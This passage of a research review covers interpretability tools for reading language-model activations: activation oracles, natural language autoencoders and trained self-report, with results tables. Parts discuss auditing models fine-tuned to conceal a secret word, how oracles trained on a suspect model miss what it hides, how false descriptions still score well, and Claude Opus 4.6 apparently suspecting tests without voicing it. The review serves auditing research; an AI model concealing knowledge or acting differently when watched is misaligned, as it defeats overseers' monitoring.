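An activation usually carries a lot of information about nearby words. An oracle could use it to reconstruct the passage and then answer from the text, as any reader of the passage could. Bauer and colleagues call this text inversion. Suppose the target model has made an algebra mistake, and someone asks the oracle why the model is about to start again. The oracle might reconstruct the algebra and find the mistake itself, whether or not the model had detected it.

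To discourage this, Bauer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write new training questions. It split a target model's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part. Each question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing LatentQA's questions with these raised the oracle's average score on AObench, their collection of tests, from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero is chance. The score rose to 0.435 when they also supplied activations from five neighbouring layers, trained on text the target model had written, and doubled s. Doubling s had little effect on the average but improved the score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%.

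They call the capability gains marginal and say that even the improved oracles hallucinate frequently. One of their results suggests that text inversion doesn't fully explain the oracles' answers. On questions about why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The second score is higher than Qwen3-8B's own score when given the full text and the same question. However, the oracle had extra training in answering questions, which could account for some of the difference.

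The secret-word test largely avoids the problem, since a perfect reconstruction of the prompt would still not contain the word.

### Blind spots from training on the suspect model

One might expect an oracle to work best if it has trained on activations from the very model it will examine. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) and trained a separate oracle on each version's activations. All the oracles started from the same model and learned the same tasks. In the versions that had trained on nothing but the game and willingly gave hints, the results were:

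| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact word or a close clue |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The highest figures need some caution because these activations came from the models' replies, and in one condition the reply was a hint. An oracle could work out "moon" from a good hint. But the oracle trained on the original model still did well when the reply was deliberately uninformative. Every oracle did worse on models that had learned to refuse requests for the word, and the gaps between the oracles were smaller.

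The failure is specific to the word. When Bersia and Gaintseva trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle from the leaf model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. The oracle from the moon model did the reverse.

The oracle's own activations still contained information about the missing word. A linear probe on a late layer of the oracle could pick it out of the five far more often than chance, though the probe may have relied partly on signs of which fine-tuned model the activation came from. The researchers then removed the adapter's changes from a few layers at a time. The word's probability recovered most when they did this to layers 18 to 23, so the oracle's training had changed how it turned the information into an answer.

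A likely reason is that a trace of the word was present in nearly every training activation, whatever the question, and was never part of the right answer. The oracle would then do best by learning to ignore it. Bersia and Gaintseva didn't test this explanation directly, but their result is a problem for auditing. Adapting an oracle to a suspect model may make the oracle miss something the model is always hiding.

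### How confident the oracle should be

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often give an answer even when they have little basis for it. Torrielli and colleagues looked for a way to tell good answers from bad ones, using the secret-word task with four oracles, 20 words and 6,000 samples for each method on each oracle. A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, they sorted the answers into ten bands by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

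ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total. Zero is perfect.

The oracles' ratings of their own confidence from 0 to 100 were useless, with errors ranging from 0.56 to 0.78. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" nearly every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher ratings, on average, to its wrong answers than to its right ones. An oracle can therefore report what another model's activations contain fairly well even if it reports its own uncertainty very poorly.

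The oracle does have some information about its uncertainty. Torrielli and colleagues offered it five labels, from "very low" to "very high", and measured the probability it gave to each. The most probable label was almost always "very high", but the probability of that label tended to be higher when the oracle's answer was correct.

Asking the question 20 times and using the share of answers that agreed as the confidence also reduced the error, to 0.057 for Qwen3-8B and to between 0.13 and 0.18 for the other models. On the same kind of task, Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only when at least eight of ten samples agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases passed the filter.

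If the auditor can list the possible answers, the oracle can score each one instead of answering freely. This raised accuracy from 41.4% to 64.6% with Qwen3-8B and from 21.7% to 59.0% with Gemma-2-9B. The oracle's free answers were often generic words like "secret" or "password", so they understated how much it could get from the activations. Scoring doesn't help an auditor who is looking for an unknown objective and so has no list of possible answers.

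### Scoring a description by rebuilding the activation

Oracles can only train on questions whose answers somebody knows. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from that code, which in this case is English text.

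Two copies of the target model do the work. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description z. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one h came from, reads z and produces a vector R(z). The researchers scale h to length one and give the verbalizer the reward

r = −‖h − R(z)‖²

so a description earns more the closer the rebuilt vector comes to the original. At each step, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of an activation, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reconstructor trains at the same time, on the same descriptions, to get closer to h. Its overall success is the fraction of variance explained:

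FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

The reward does not require the text to be readable, and in some early runs it became garbled while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. During reinforcement learning, they also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from this starting point. Training on the summaries alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the descriptions probably did not contain a hidden code.

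The descriptions can be useful. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

In another case, the model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activation at the line break. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme, typically ending the line with "mouse" or "house". So at least some words in a description correspond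 to something that affects the model's output.

### Why a false description can score well

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, calls an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can pick out an activation without being true of it.

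They imagine a description that links the state to apologetic words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is choosing a gentle way to give bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part to find the right region of activation space. Deleting the second part, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the edit moved the rebuilt vector. To find out which account is right, a researcher would have to alter the state and see what happens to the model's behaviour.

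*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. The source text explained that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description included the words "his actual full name is Kristopher Ellis" and then offered two more invented names. All three names are wrong, but they still convey that the text is giving a person's real name, which narrows down the activation considerably.

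*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) puts numbers on how little a false claim costs. The rebuilt vector already misses the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token of the description moves the rebuilt vector by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. If the angle were exactly 90 degrees, the new error would be roughly

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

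Substituting a fluent but false description also increased the measured angular error by 0.06 degrees. Substituting the description of a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees. The reward therefore distinguishes activations very well but does almost nothing to correct a wrong detail.

### Does training make the descriptions more truthful?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hoped the reward would somewhat favour true claims. They deleted claims from descriptions one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims about the source text did more damage than deleting false ones. But among false claims, deleting one on a related subject did more damage than deleting one on an unrelated subject. Šekrst and Geld take this to mean that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the subject, and that true claims help more mainly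 because they tend to be closest. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training, although a reward that effectively favoured truth should have lowered it.

Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. They also examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions these autoencoders wrote were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Yet another model, given only a description, picked the real continuation of the text from ten options at least 96.6% of the time.

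The percentages of unsupported claims probably overstate how much is false, because the judge, a language model, counted a claim as supported only if the source text stated or implied it. A correct claim that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit" would fail that test if the word hadn't appeared yet. The strict test doesn't explain the invented names, though, and a reader who sees only the description can't tell the true claims from the false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for themes and for claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, since these are more often true.

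The reward can also ignore true information. Lek and colleagues give a small example in which an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. For activations of length one, the lowest possible average error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. With no description, the four directions cancel, μ is zero and the error is 2. The true description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right also cancel, so the error is still 2 and the verbalizer gains nothing.

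Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards the description for helping to remove the noise. "Horizontal" now helps whenever the noisy copy could be either up or right. In their own runs, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 83.7% with the standard method to 71.9% with Flow-NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 77.8% to 60.8% for Gemma-3-12B. Overall usefulness stayed about the same. Most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, which isn't surprising, because this reward doesn't check them against the source either.

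### Claims with no text to check against

Researchers can check a description's claims about the source text against the text itself, but they can't do this for claims about what the model believes, which are the ones an auditor would most like to have. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested when it doesn't say so. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the transcript if any of them mentioned a test. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced a suspicion.

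The rate went up when they added a vector for being tested to the model's activations, down when they subtracted it, and generally down when they rewrote the test prompts to look more realistic. So the descriptions are tracking something real, but Šekrst and Geld point out that it need not be a belief about being tested. A representation of the prompt as artificial, or as formatted like a benchmark, would probably respond the same way to all these changes.

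### When the reader is no longer the model

An oracle shares all of its weights with the target model except for the adapters. Its answers still aren't the target's reports on itself, because the target never receives the question and doesn't generate the answer. This independence is useful to an auditor. In the Taboo experiments, for example, the oracle reveals a word that the target has learned to keep secret.

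A correct secret word meets two of Lindsey's criteria, since it is accurate and depends on the activation. But it isn't evidence that the target model represents the fact that it is thinking of that word. It doesn't even show that the target could learn to name the word when asked, which is why researchers also train models to report on themselves.

An oracle's success also doesn't demonstrate privileged access. Starting from a copy may help, because directions in activation space should represent much the same things in both models. But the oracle was also trained on a million examples, and an unrelated model might learn to read the same activations from them. Karvonen and colleagues focused on oracles that read their own base model or fine-tuned versions of it, so their results can't separate the effect of starting from a copy from the effect of training.

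Shared weights also make it harder to tell where an answer came from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from invented documents about a University of Oxford study of biases in AI training. The autoencoder's own training text contained none of these documents, but its descriptions sometimes named the study. The researchers interpret this as drawing out the target's hidden knowledge. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so it had learned about the study too. The name may have come from the activation, or the verbalizer may have filled it in from what it had learned in training when the activation contained something vaguer.

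## Whose knowledge does a decoded description contain?

As with Plato's name, a correct fact in a description may come from the verbalizer's own knowledge instead of the target's activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how often that explanation is enough. They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. This differs from a model's privileged access to its own states. In practice, their experiments test whether a description contains anything the verbalizer could not have worked out from the target's input text.

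### A model that sees only the text

Li and colleagues started with a set of facts that earlier researchers had used to evaluate both Patchscopes and the decoder from *LatentQA*. Each item has a subject, a relation and an answer, such as the United States, its currency and the dollar. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was both the target and the verbalizer. Patchscopes inserted a single activation. The trained verbalizer, called LIT after its training method (latent interpretation tuning), received an activation for every token of the source text. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the source text and the question without any activations. They counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens.

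| Question | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| The country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| The company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

LIT did significantly better than the baseline on the two sports questions and significantly worse on foods, and their averages were the same. With Ministral-8B instead of Llama, the text-only model scored highest at 0.68, compared with 0.61 for LIT and 0.27 for Patchscopes.

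LIT must still have used the activations, because it was never given the source text and had to get from them at least that the text was about the United States. But once it has the subject, it can supply "dollar" from what it learned in training, so we can't tell from its score whether the activations also contained "dollar". The original Patchscopes test had the same problem, because it included only facts that GPT-J had already learned.

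The Patchscopes column is less trustworthy than the other two. An answer counted if any insertion layer produced it, and the average rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when Li and colleagues ran the same jobs one after another instead of in parallel. This change shouldn't affect a model's answers, so something in the set-up was evidently unstable. Even 0.49 is well below the text-only score.

The inspection prompt can also supply part of an answer. In one example, the source text mentioned the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, and the activations were the same throughout. LIT completed "The official currency of x" with the fifty-cent coin and "The monetary unit of x" with the New Zealand dollar. It corrected a wrong currency when the prompt presented it as an unsure guess, but answered that it was "indeed the Shekel" when the prompt firmly asserted a wrong currency. Harmless rewordings lowered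 LIT's accuracy by only 0.044 on average, but one of them reduced its accuracy on foods by as much as 60%.

### Rebuilding the text from the activations

To see whether text inversion could explain LIT's scores, Li and colleagues trained separate models on 8.8 million passages to reproduce each passage from its layer 15 activations. With the activations for every token, the models reconstructed new texts almost perfectly, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. They scored only between 6 and 13 when given just the last token's activation. These reconstructions tended to keep the sentence structure but lose specific details. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

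The researchers then gave each rebuilt text and its question to an ordinary Llama model that received no activations. With texts rebuilt from all the activations, its average score was again 0.64. With texts rebuilt from a single activation, the best version averaged about 0.31, somewhat less than Patchscopes scored with its many attempts. With only one insertion layer, Patchscopes averaged about 0.10, and the rebuilt texts did better on five of the six questions.

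Inversion is therefore sufficient to explain LIT's scores on this test, although the experiment doesn't show that LIT works this way internally. It explains results from single activations less well, because the reconstruction loses so many names and places. A verbalizer that reliably names something specific from one activation must be extracting more information from it than these inverters did.

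*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) turns the same two steps into a method. One model rebuilds the source text from a single activation without seeing any question, and a separate model answers questions from the rebuilt text. When an answer is wrong, an auditor can check whether the rebuilt text contained the information. On questions about short texts that Llama-3.1-8B had processed, the method scored 0.61, compared with 0.48 for a verbalizer trained on *LatentQA*, 0.42 for an activation oracle and 0.03 for Patchscopes.

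The comparison somewhat overstates the method's performance. The model that judged the answers had also supplied the reward in training. Before the training stage that used this reward, the method scored 0.46, slightly below the *LatentQA* verbalizer. After it, 28% of the rebuilt texts were at least half repetition. The inverter is also a language model, so it can add its own knowledge when it rebuilds the text, as in the Emirates Stadium example above. Every question was about the source text, so even a perfect score would not measure the target's knowledge beyond that text.

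It would be easier to tell whose knowledge a description contains if the target and the verbalizer were unrelated models that knew different things. When Li and colleagues had Ministral describe Llama's activations, LIT's accuracy fell to between 0 and 0.20, possibly because they hadn't trained it well enough. Zhao and colleagues had more success with Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from another developer, which rebuilt Llama's texts about as usefully as Llama did, scoring 0.62.

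### PersonaQA: people who exist only in the target

Li and colleagues made the two models' knowledge differ by teaching the target new facts. They invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game. For each person, language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews, and the researchers fine-tuned the target on them. They then gave the target the sentence "My name is" followed by a person's name, a prompt it had not seen in training. The verbalizer had to complete phrases such as "The favorite sport of x" from the resulting activations. The input contains only the name, so reconstructing it would not reveal the answer.

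The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions:

| | Original | Shuffled | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mohammad Aziz | Mohammad Aziz | Gravos Brixuna |
| Country | Pakistan | France | Veloria |
| Sport | Cricket | Skiing | Zephyrball |
| Board game | Scrabble | Ticket to Ride | Lexical Read |

In the original version, the facts fit the name, so a verbalizer that recovers "Mohammad Aziz" can guess Pakistan and cricket without learning anything about the target. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, but a model that saw only the sentence did so 36% of the time, and that model's long-winded answers probably lowered its score.

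Shuffling breaks the link between names and facts. LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. Patchscopes still got 24% of sports and 27% of board games right, but this is weak evidence of reading because it had many attempts, and there are few enough popular sports that some guesses will be right. When Li and colleagues gave a text-only model the same number of guesses, it got 19% on each.

They also scored LIT's answers about the shuffled target against the original facts, which this target had never been taught. LIT named the original country 94% of the time. They take this as a sign that the answers came from the verbalizer's own knowledge. But the target was also a Llama model and had presumably associated the name Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning left that association in place, "Pakistan" could still have come from the activations.

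The fantasy version removes both problems. Neither model has any associations with Gravos Brixuna, and guessing among real sports can't produce Zephyrball, so a correct answer would have to come from what the target learned in fine-tuning.

LIT and Patchscopes both scored zero on all six attributes, even though the target knew the facts. When prompted directly with phrases such as "x is from", it scored between 0.50 on board games and 0.92 on music. The scores with Ministral were also zero, except for one Patchscopes output that counted as a success because the answer happened to appear inside a longer word.

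### A verbalizer that knows more than its target

For the reverse test, Li and colleagues made a larger fantasy set with 200 people and at most ten possible answers for each attribute. They taught a verbalizer facts about 160 of the people, then had it describe activations from an ordinary Llama model that had learned about none of them. A verbalizer that only translated activations would score zero. LIT averaged 0.27 over the six attributes, and Patchscopes averaged 0.37.

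Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, since the verbalizer now had a short list of invented sports and foods to choose from. With ten equally common answers, guessing would be right 10% of the time. But the target didn't have these facts, so none of them came from it, whether the verbalizer guessed or recognised the names.

The scores were no better when the target did know the facts. When the researchers tested the same kind of verbalizer on the 40 people the verbalizer had not learned about, LIT averaged 0.24 and Patchscopes 0.35. The comparison is rough because the names may have differed between the two conditions. Still, if the verbalizer drew much on the target's knowledge, one would expect noticeably higher scores when the target knew the facts.

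An experiment with the shuffled facts supports the same conclusion. When the verbalizer hadn't learned them, accuracy in the first ten layers was 1–3% if the target hadn't learned them either and 2–3% if it had. When both models had learned the facts, accuracy rose to 19–35%. The results don't include the case where only the verbalizer had learned them, so they can't show how much of that rise came from the verbalizer alone.

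### What a score of zero can mean

The reverse test is good evidence that verbalizers supply facts of their own. Li and colleagues also suggest that a verbalizer may need training on the same data as the model it inspects. The zeros on the fantasy version are much weaker evidence for this, because they have at least two other explanations.

The facts may not have been in the activations, because a model stores what it learned about Gravos Brixuna in its weights and the facts reach an activation only if the model retrieves them. It doesn't need to retrieve a favourite sport to process "My name is Gravos Brixuna". Bersia and Gaintseva found that even a secret word is easier to read from activations at some times than others. They took the difference between the average activations of each fine-tuned model and the original, and checked how highly that difference ranked the secret word. The word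 ranked high when cooperative models were giving hints. When models trained to refuse were turning down a request or answering an unrelated one, the ranking was sometimes close to what shuffled labels would give.

To check directly whether the activations contained the facts, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on layer 15 activations at the last token of "My name is x". They used 160 people from the larger fantasy set for training and the other 40 for testing. The invented facts are unrelated to the names, so a probe can beat guessing only if the activations carry something the target has learned. The probe's accuracy ranged from 18% on countries to 38% on foods, averaging about 25%. The target scored between 78% and 97% on every attribute except country, where it scored 20%.

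The probe was too weak to show that 25% is the most any verbalizer could have achieved. It was trained on 160 examples, each an activation of 4,096 numbers from one token at one layer, and its fitting procedure ran for only five iterations. The test included 40 people, so each one changes the score by 2.5 percentage points, and the lowest scores are hard to distinguish from guessing. The results suggest that some of the facts were present at that token, but they don't show how many, or whether a better probe would have found the rest somewhere else.

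The other explanation is that the facts were present but the verbalizer couldn't put them into words. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles failed to output secret words that a probe could still find inside the oracles themselves. Bauer and colleagues describe a milder case. On a yes-or-no task about whether a model was being sycophantic, an activation oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than chance, because it almost always answered "No". But it gave "Yes" a relatively higher score when "Yes" was correct. Given one case where the answer was "Yes" and one where it was "No", its scores would rank them correctly 83% of the time.

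The fantasy version makes this kind of failure especially likely. To succeed, the verbalizer has to write "Zephyrball", a word it has never seen, from a direction that represents Zephyrball only in the fine-tuned target. The invented words rule out guessing, but they also make the answer very hard to produce. A fairer test would list several invented sports and compare the probability the verbalizer gives to each, as Torrielli and colleagues did with candidate secret words.

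In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, some of the target's knowledge did reach the verbalizer's output. The target had learned the shuffled facts, and the verbalizer only the original ones. The researchers gave the target a list of someone's attributes ending in "Their name is", so that it had to retrieve the name. The verbalizer produced part of the right name 3% of the time at layer 20 and 14% at layers 30 and 31. When the target, like the verbalizer, had learned the original facts, the score was zero. Li and colleagues point out that inserting an activation at the layer it came from, in a closely related model, amounts to finishing the target's own computation. The verbalizer also never produced a full name, and they suggest using the logit lens instead. Those are fair reasons not to be impressed with the verbalizer, but part of the name did come from the target, at the point where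 the target was about to output it.

### Activation oracles on the same test

Li and colleagues tested only one kind of trained verbalizer. Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles, which had trained on far more varied questions, on a version of PersonaQA. The oracles' training used only activations from the original models, so they could not have learned the new facts from it.

On the three open models, the untrained verbalizer was right about 5% of the time and the fully trained oracle about 14%. When Karvonen and colleagues asked the fine-tuned open models directly, the models answered more than 80% of the same kind of question correctly, so the oracles recovered only a small part of the information these models could report. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time.

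These figures don't contradict the zeros on the fantasy version, because Karvonen and colleagues used shuffled facts. They chose that version because its answers are real words that the oracle has already learned. The original dataset wasn't public, so they built their own with guidance from Li and colleagues, using 100 people and, in some cases, larger targets. The closest comparison is LIT's average of between 3% and 4% on Li and colleagues' shuffled version.

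Guessing is still possible with real words, though it probably doesn't account for 14%. Karvonen and colleagues say that many answers apply to only three to five of the 100 people, so giving one of those answers every time would be right 3–5% of the time. Guessing a more popular answer, such as football, could be right more often. A stricter control would run the same oracle on the same names with a target that had never learned the facts, to measure how often the oracle is right by luck.

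The 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5 is harder to interpret. For its oracle, unlike the others, the researchers trained all the weights, replaced activations instead of adding them, and used a single middle layer. The mixture of training tasks made no clear difference to the oracle's score. Karvonen and colleagues think the target model may also have learned the facts differently.

So an oracle can recover some facts that are absent from both the input text and its own training. This counts against the suggestion that verbalizers need to share the target's training data. The secret-word experiments also count against it, because training oracles on the suspect model's activations made them worse at finding that model's secret word.

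The fine-tuned target models that answered questions like "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?" correctly more than 80% of the time were right only about 55% of the time on yes-or-no versions like "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?", where guessing gives 50%. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not represent the facts robustly, which would limit any verbalizer. Yet for Llama and Qwen, the oracles did better on the yes-or-no questions than the targets did. Some of this advantage may just be familiarity with the format, since the oracles had trained on hundreds of thousands of yes-or-no questions and the targets on biographies and interviews. But the oracles had to get the facts from the targets' activations, which the targets themselves used less well.

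## Models trained to report on themselves

An activation oracle answers questions about a target model, which never receives those questions. Researchers can also train the target model to report on its own activations. It then receives questions about its own state, as in concept injection, but like a trained verbalizer, it has learned from examples with known answers.

### Teaching a 7B model to report a brief injection

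Lindsey suggested that a little training might remove the large differences he found between models. Fonseca Rivera (2025) tried this on DeepSeek-7B, a small open model, in *Training Introspective Behavior*. He built concept vectors using Lindsey's method, scaled them to length one and added them at layer 20 of 32. He added them only at the last token of the prompt, whereas Lindsey's vectors stay active throughout the reply. The model names the concept several tokens later, so it can get the name only from the results stored at that position.

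The training examples used 40 words such as "castle", "spider" and "truth". Half of the examples had an injection, and the model learned to reply "I detect an injected thought about" followed by the word. For the other half, which had no injection, the model learned to reply "I do not detect any injected thoughts." The injection strength varied from 40 to 100, and the question had five wordings, one of which told the model to run an internal diagnostic. The training changed only a LoRA adapter of about 31 million weights.

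Before training, the model passed one of 240 injection trials. It usually replied that it was an AI language model and couldn't detect thoughts. After training, it was tested on 20 words it had not practised, and it claimed a detection on 95% of these trials at every strength. It named the right word on 85% of trials (17 of 20) at strength 40, though with so few words the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%. At strength 100 it named the right word on 55% of trials and tended to get stuck repeating itself. The model correctly identified "volcano" and "octopus" at all four strengths but never identified "origami", which it called "lie", one of the training words, at strength 40.

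The trained model made no false claims in 60 trials without an injection, compared with four before training. This result is weaker than it looks. Fonseca Rivera ran one such trial for each of his 60 words, but the word was neither injected nor mentioned in the prompt, so the trials could differ only in the wording of the question and in random sampling. The model had also been trained to answer "I do not detect" to questions of this kind. Fonseca Rivera reports no trials with random vectors, or with unrelated questions during an injection, so it is unclear what else would make the model report a detection.

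He claims three of Lindsey's four criteria for this task: accuracy, grounding and internality. For internality, he relies on the rule that the model must report a detection before it names the word. But every training example used that order, so the trained model would follow it however it arrived at the word. The brief injection supports a better argument. The replies "I detect" and "I do not" diverge at the second word, before the model has written anything that could reveal an injection, so its choice can't depend on its own output.

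Fonseca Rivera doesn't claim that the model meets the fourth criterion, metacognitive representation. He thinks the model has learned a "transferable decoding skill", which turns a direction into a word and could work without the model representing that its state is unusual.

### Finding the disturbed sentence

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, by Hahami, Sinha and Jain, drops the question "Do you detect an injected thought?" because an injection pushes Llama-3.1-8B towards "yes" just as much when the model is asked whether the Moon is made of green cheese. In an appendix, they draw the opposite conclusion from the same correlation, apparently by mistake. They use the same two tests as *Detecting the Disturbance*. The model has to find the injected sentence in one and compare the strengths of two injections in the other.

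The tests before any training used 1,000 concept vectors at many layers and strengths in six models. When choosing among five sentences, where guessing would be right 20% of the time, the 3B version of Llama chose correctly about 65% of the time at its best setting and the 8B version about 88%. The 1B version did no better than guessing.

For each training example, they added a concept vector to one of ten sentences and trained the model to complete "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE" with the right number. The layer and strength varied between examples. They tested on 50 new concepts, though the sentences came from the same pool of 100. These are the averages over all the layers and strengths they tested:

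| Model | Finding the sentence, before | After | Comparing strengths, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 30.2% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

The 1B model clearly learned the task it had practised. The paper also claims that the skill carried over to comparing the strengths of injections, which none of the models had practised. It cites a variant in which the 1B model also learned to name the concept, and its average score on comparing strengths rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. But guessing would score about 50% on this balanced two-way choice. The untrained model picked the weaker injection more often than the stronger one, so training may have removed that tendency without teaching the model to compare strengths. At the best combination of settings, the score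 rose from 49.9% to 100%, which is much better evidence of transfer, but with an average near 50%, the model must have done no better than guessing at many other settings.

The two larger models already scored 100% on both tests at their best settings before training, so training could only widen the range of layers and strengths at which they succeed. That 100% is hard to reconcile with the peaks of 65% and 88% on the easier version with five sentences. It is also unclear why, for the 8B model trained with random vectors, the main table repeats the untrained model's scores while an appendix gives 10% on both tests, including the one where guessing gives 50%.

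Training on random vectors raised the 1B model's average to only 14.9%, compared with 60.6% for concept vectors. If the task only required spotting a disturbed position, either kind of vector should have taught it. The model may instead have learned to find the sentence that seems to contain an out-of-place concept. That skill would also be useful for reading ordinary text, such as a sentence about a bookshelf with "volcano" in the middle. A trial that put the odd word in the text itself would show whether the trained model can distinguish it from an injected concept.

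### Did the training uncover an ability or install one?

Hahami, Sinha and Jain write that training unlocks a capacity the model already had. This is fair for the 3B and 8B models, which could do the task at some settings from the start. It is harder to defend for the 1B model, which reached only 15.4% with ten sentences at its best setting.

DeepSeek's score before training is inconclusive because the model usually refused to take part. Training that only stopped the refusals might also have raised the score.

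"Volcano" wasn't among the 40 training words, so the model must already have had some way to get from the volcano vector to the word. An obvious candidate is that the vector directly makes the word more likely, since the trained reply leaves room for exactly one noun. In Macar and colleagues' test of forced identification, Gemma3-27B named the concept more than half the time with no such training. Running the same test on the untrained DeepSeek would show how much of the 85% came from the training. Pepper and colleagues' adapter also suggests that naming needs little training, since 4,097 trained numbers were enough for a frozen Llama to name most topics.

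The choice between "I detect" and "I do not" is a better candidate for an ability that training added. A concept vector doesn't favour either answer, and the untrained model claimed a detection on only three of 240 trials with an injection, compared with four of 60 trials without one. Even so, the training may have connected an existing signal to a new response. Testing this would require examining the inside of the network before and after training, as Macar and colleagues did for preference training.

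*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, favours the view that fine-tuning brings out a latent ability. It argues that a copy of the target model usually learns to explain the target's activations better than a different model does, which suggests that the target already has much of what the task requires. This argument depends on the comparisons between copies and other models, and on why the copies do better.

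### Explaining its own features and another model's

The most detailed comparison is *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, by Belinda Li and colleagues (a different Li from the one behind PersonaQA). They hypothesize that a model trained to explain its own computations will explain them more accurately than other models trained to do the same. They get the correct answers from existing interpretability methods and fine-tune several explainer models on the same answers.

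The first set of questions is about features that a sparse autoencoder found in Llama-3.1-8B, each with an automatic label. The researchers insert the feature's direction as if it were a word, ask what it means, and train the explainer to write the label. For Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, they also train a matrix that converts Llama-3.1-8B's vectors into ones the explainer can use. They score the explainers in two ways. On features left out of training, a judge model compares the description with the label. On whole activations from web text, which none of the explainers had practised, the score depends on how well the description predicts where similar activations occur. Both run up to 100:

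| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the nearest training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, best of five scales | 40.1 | 43.3 |

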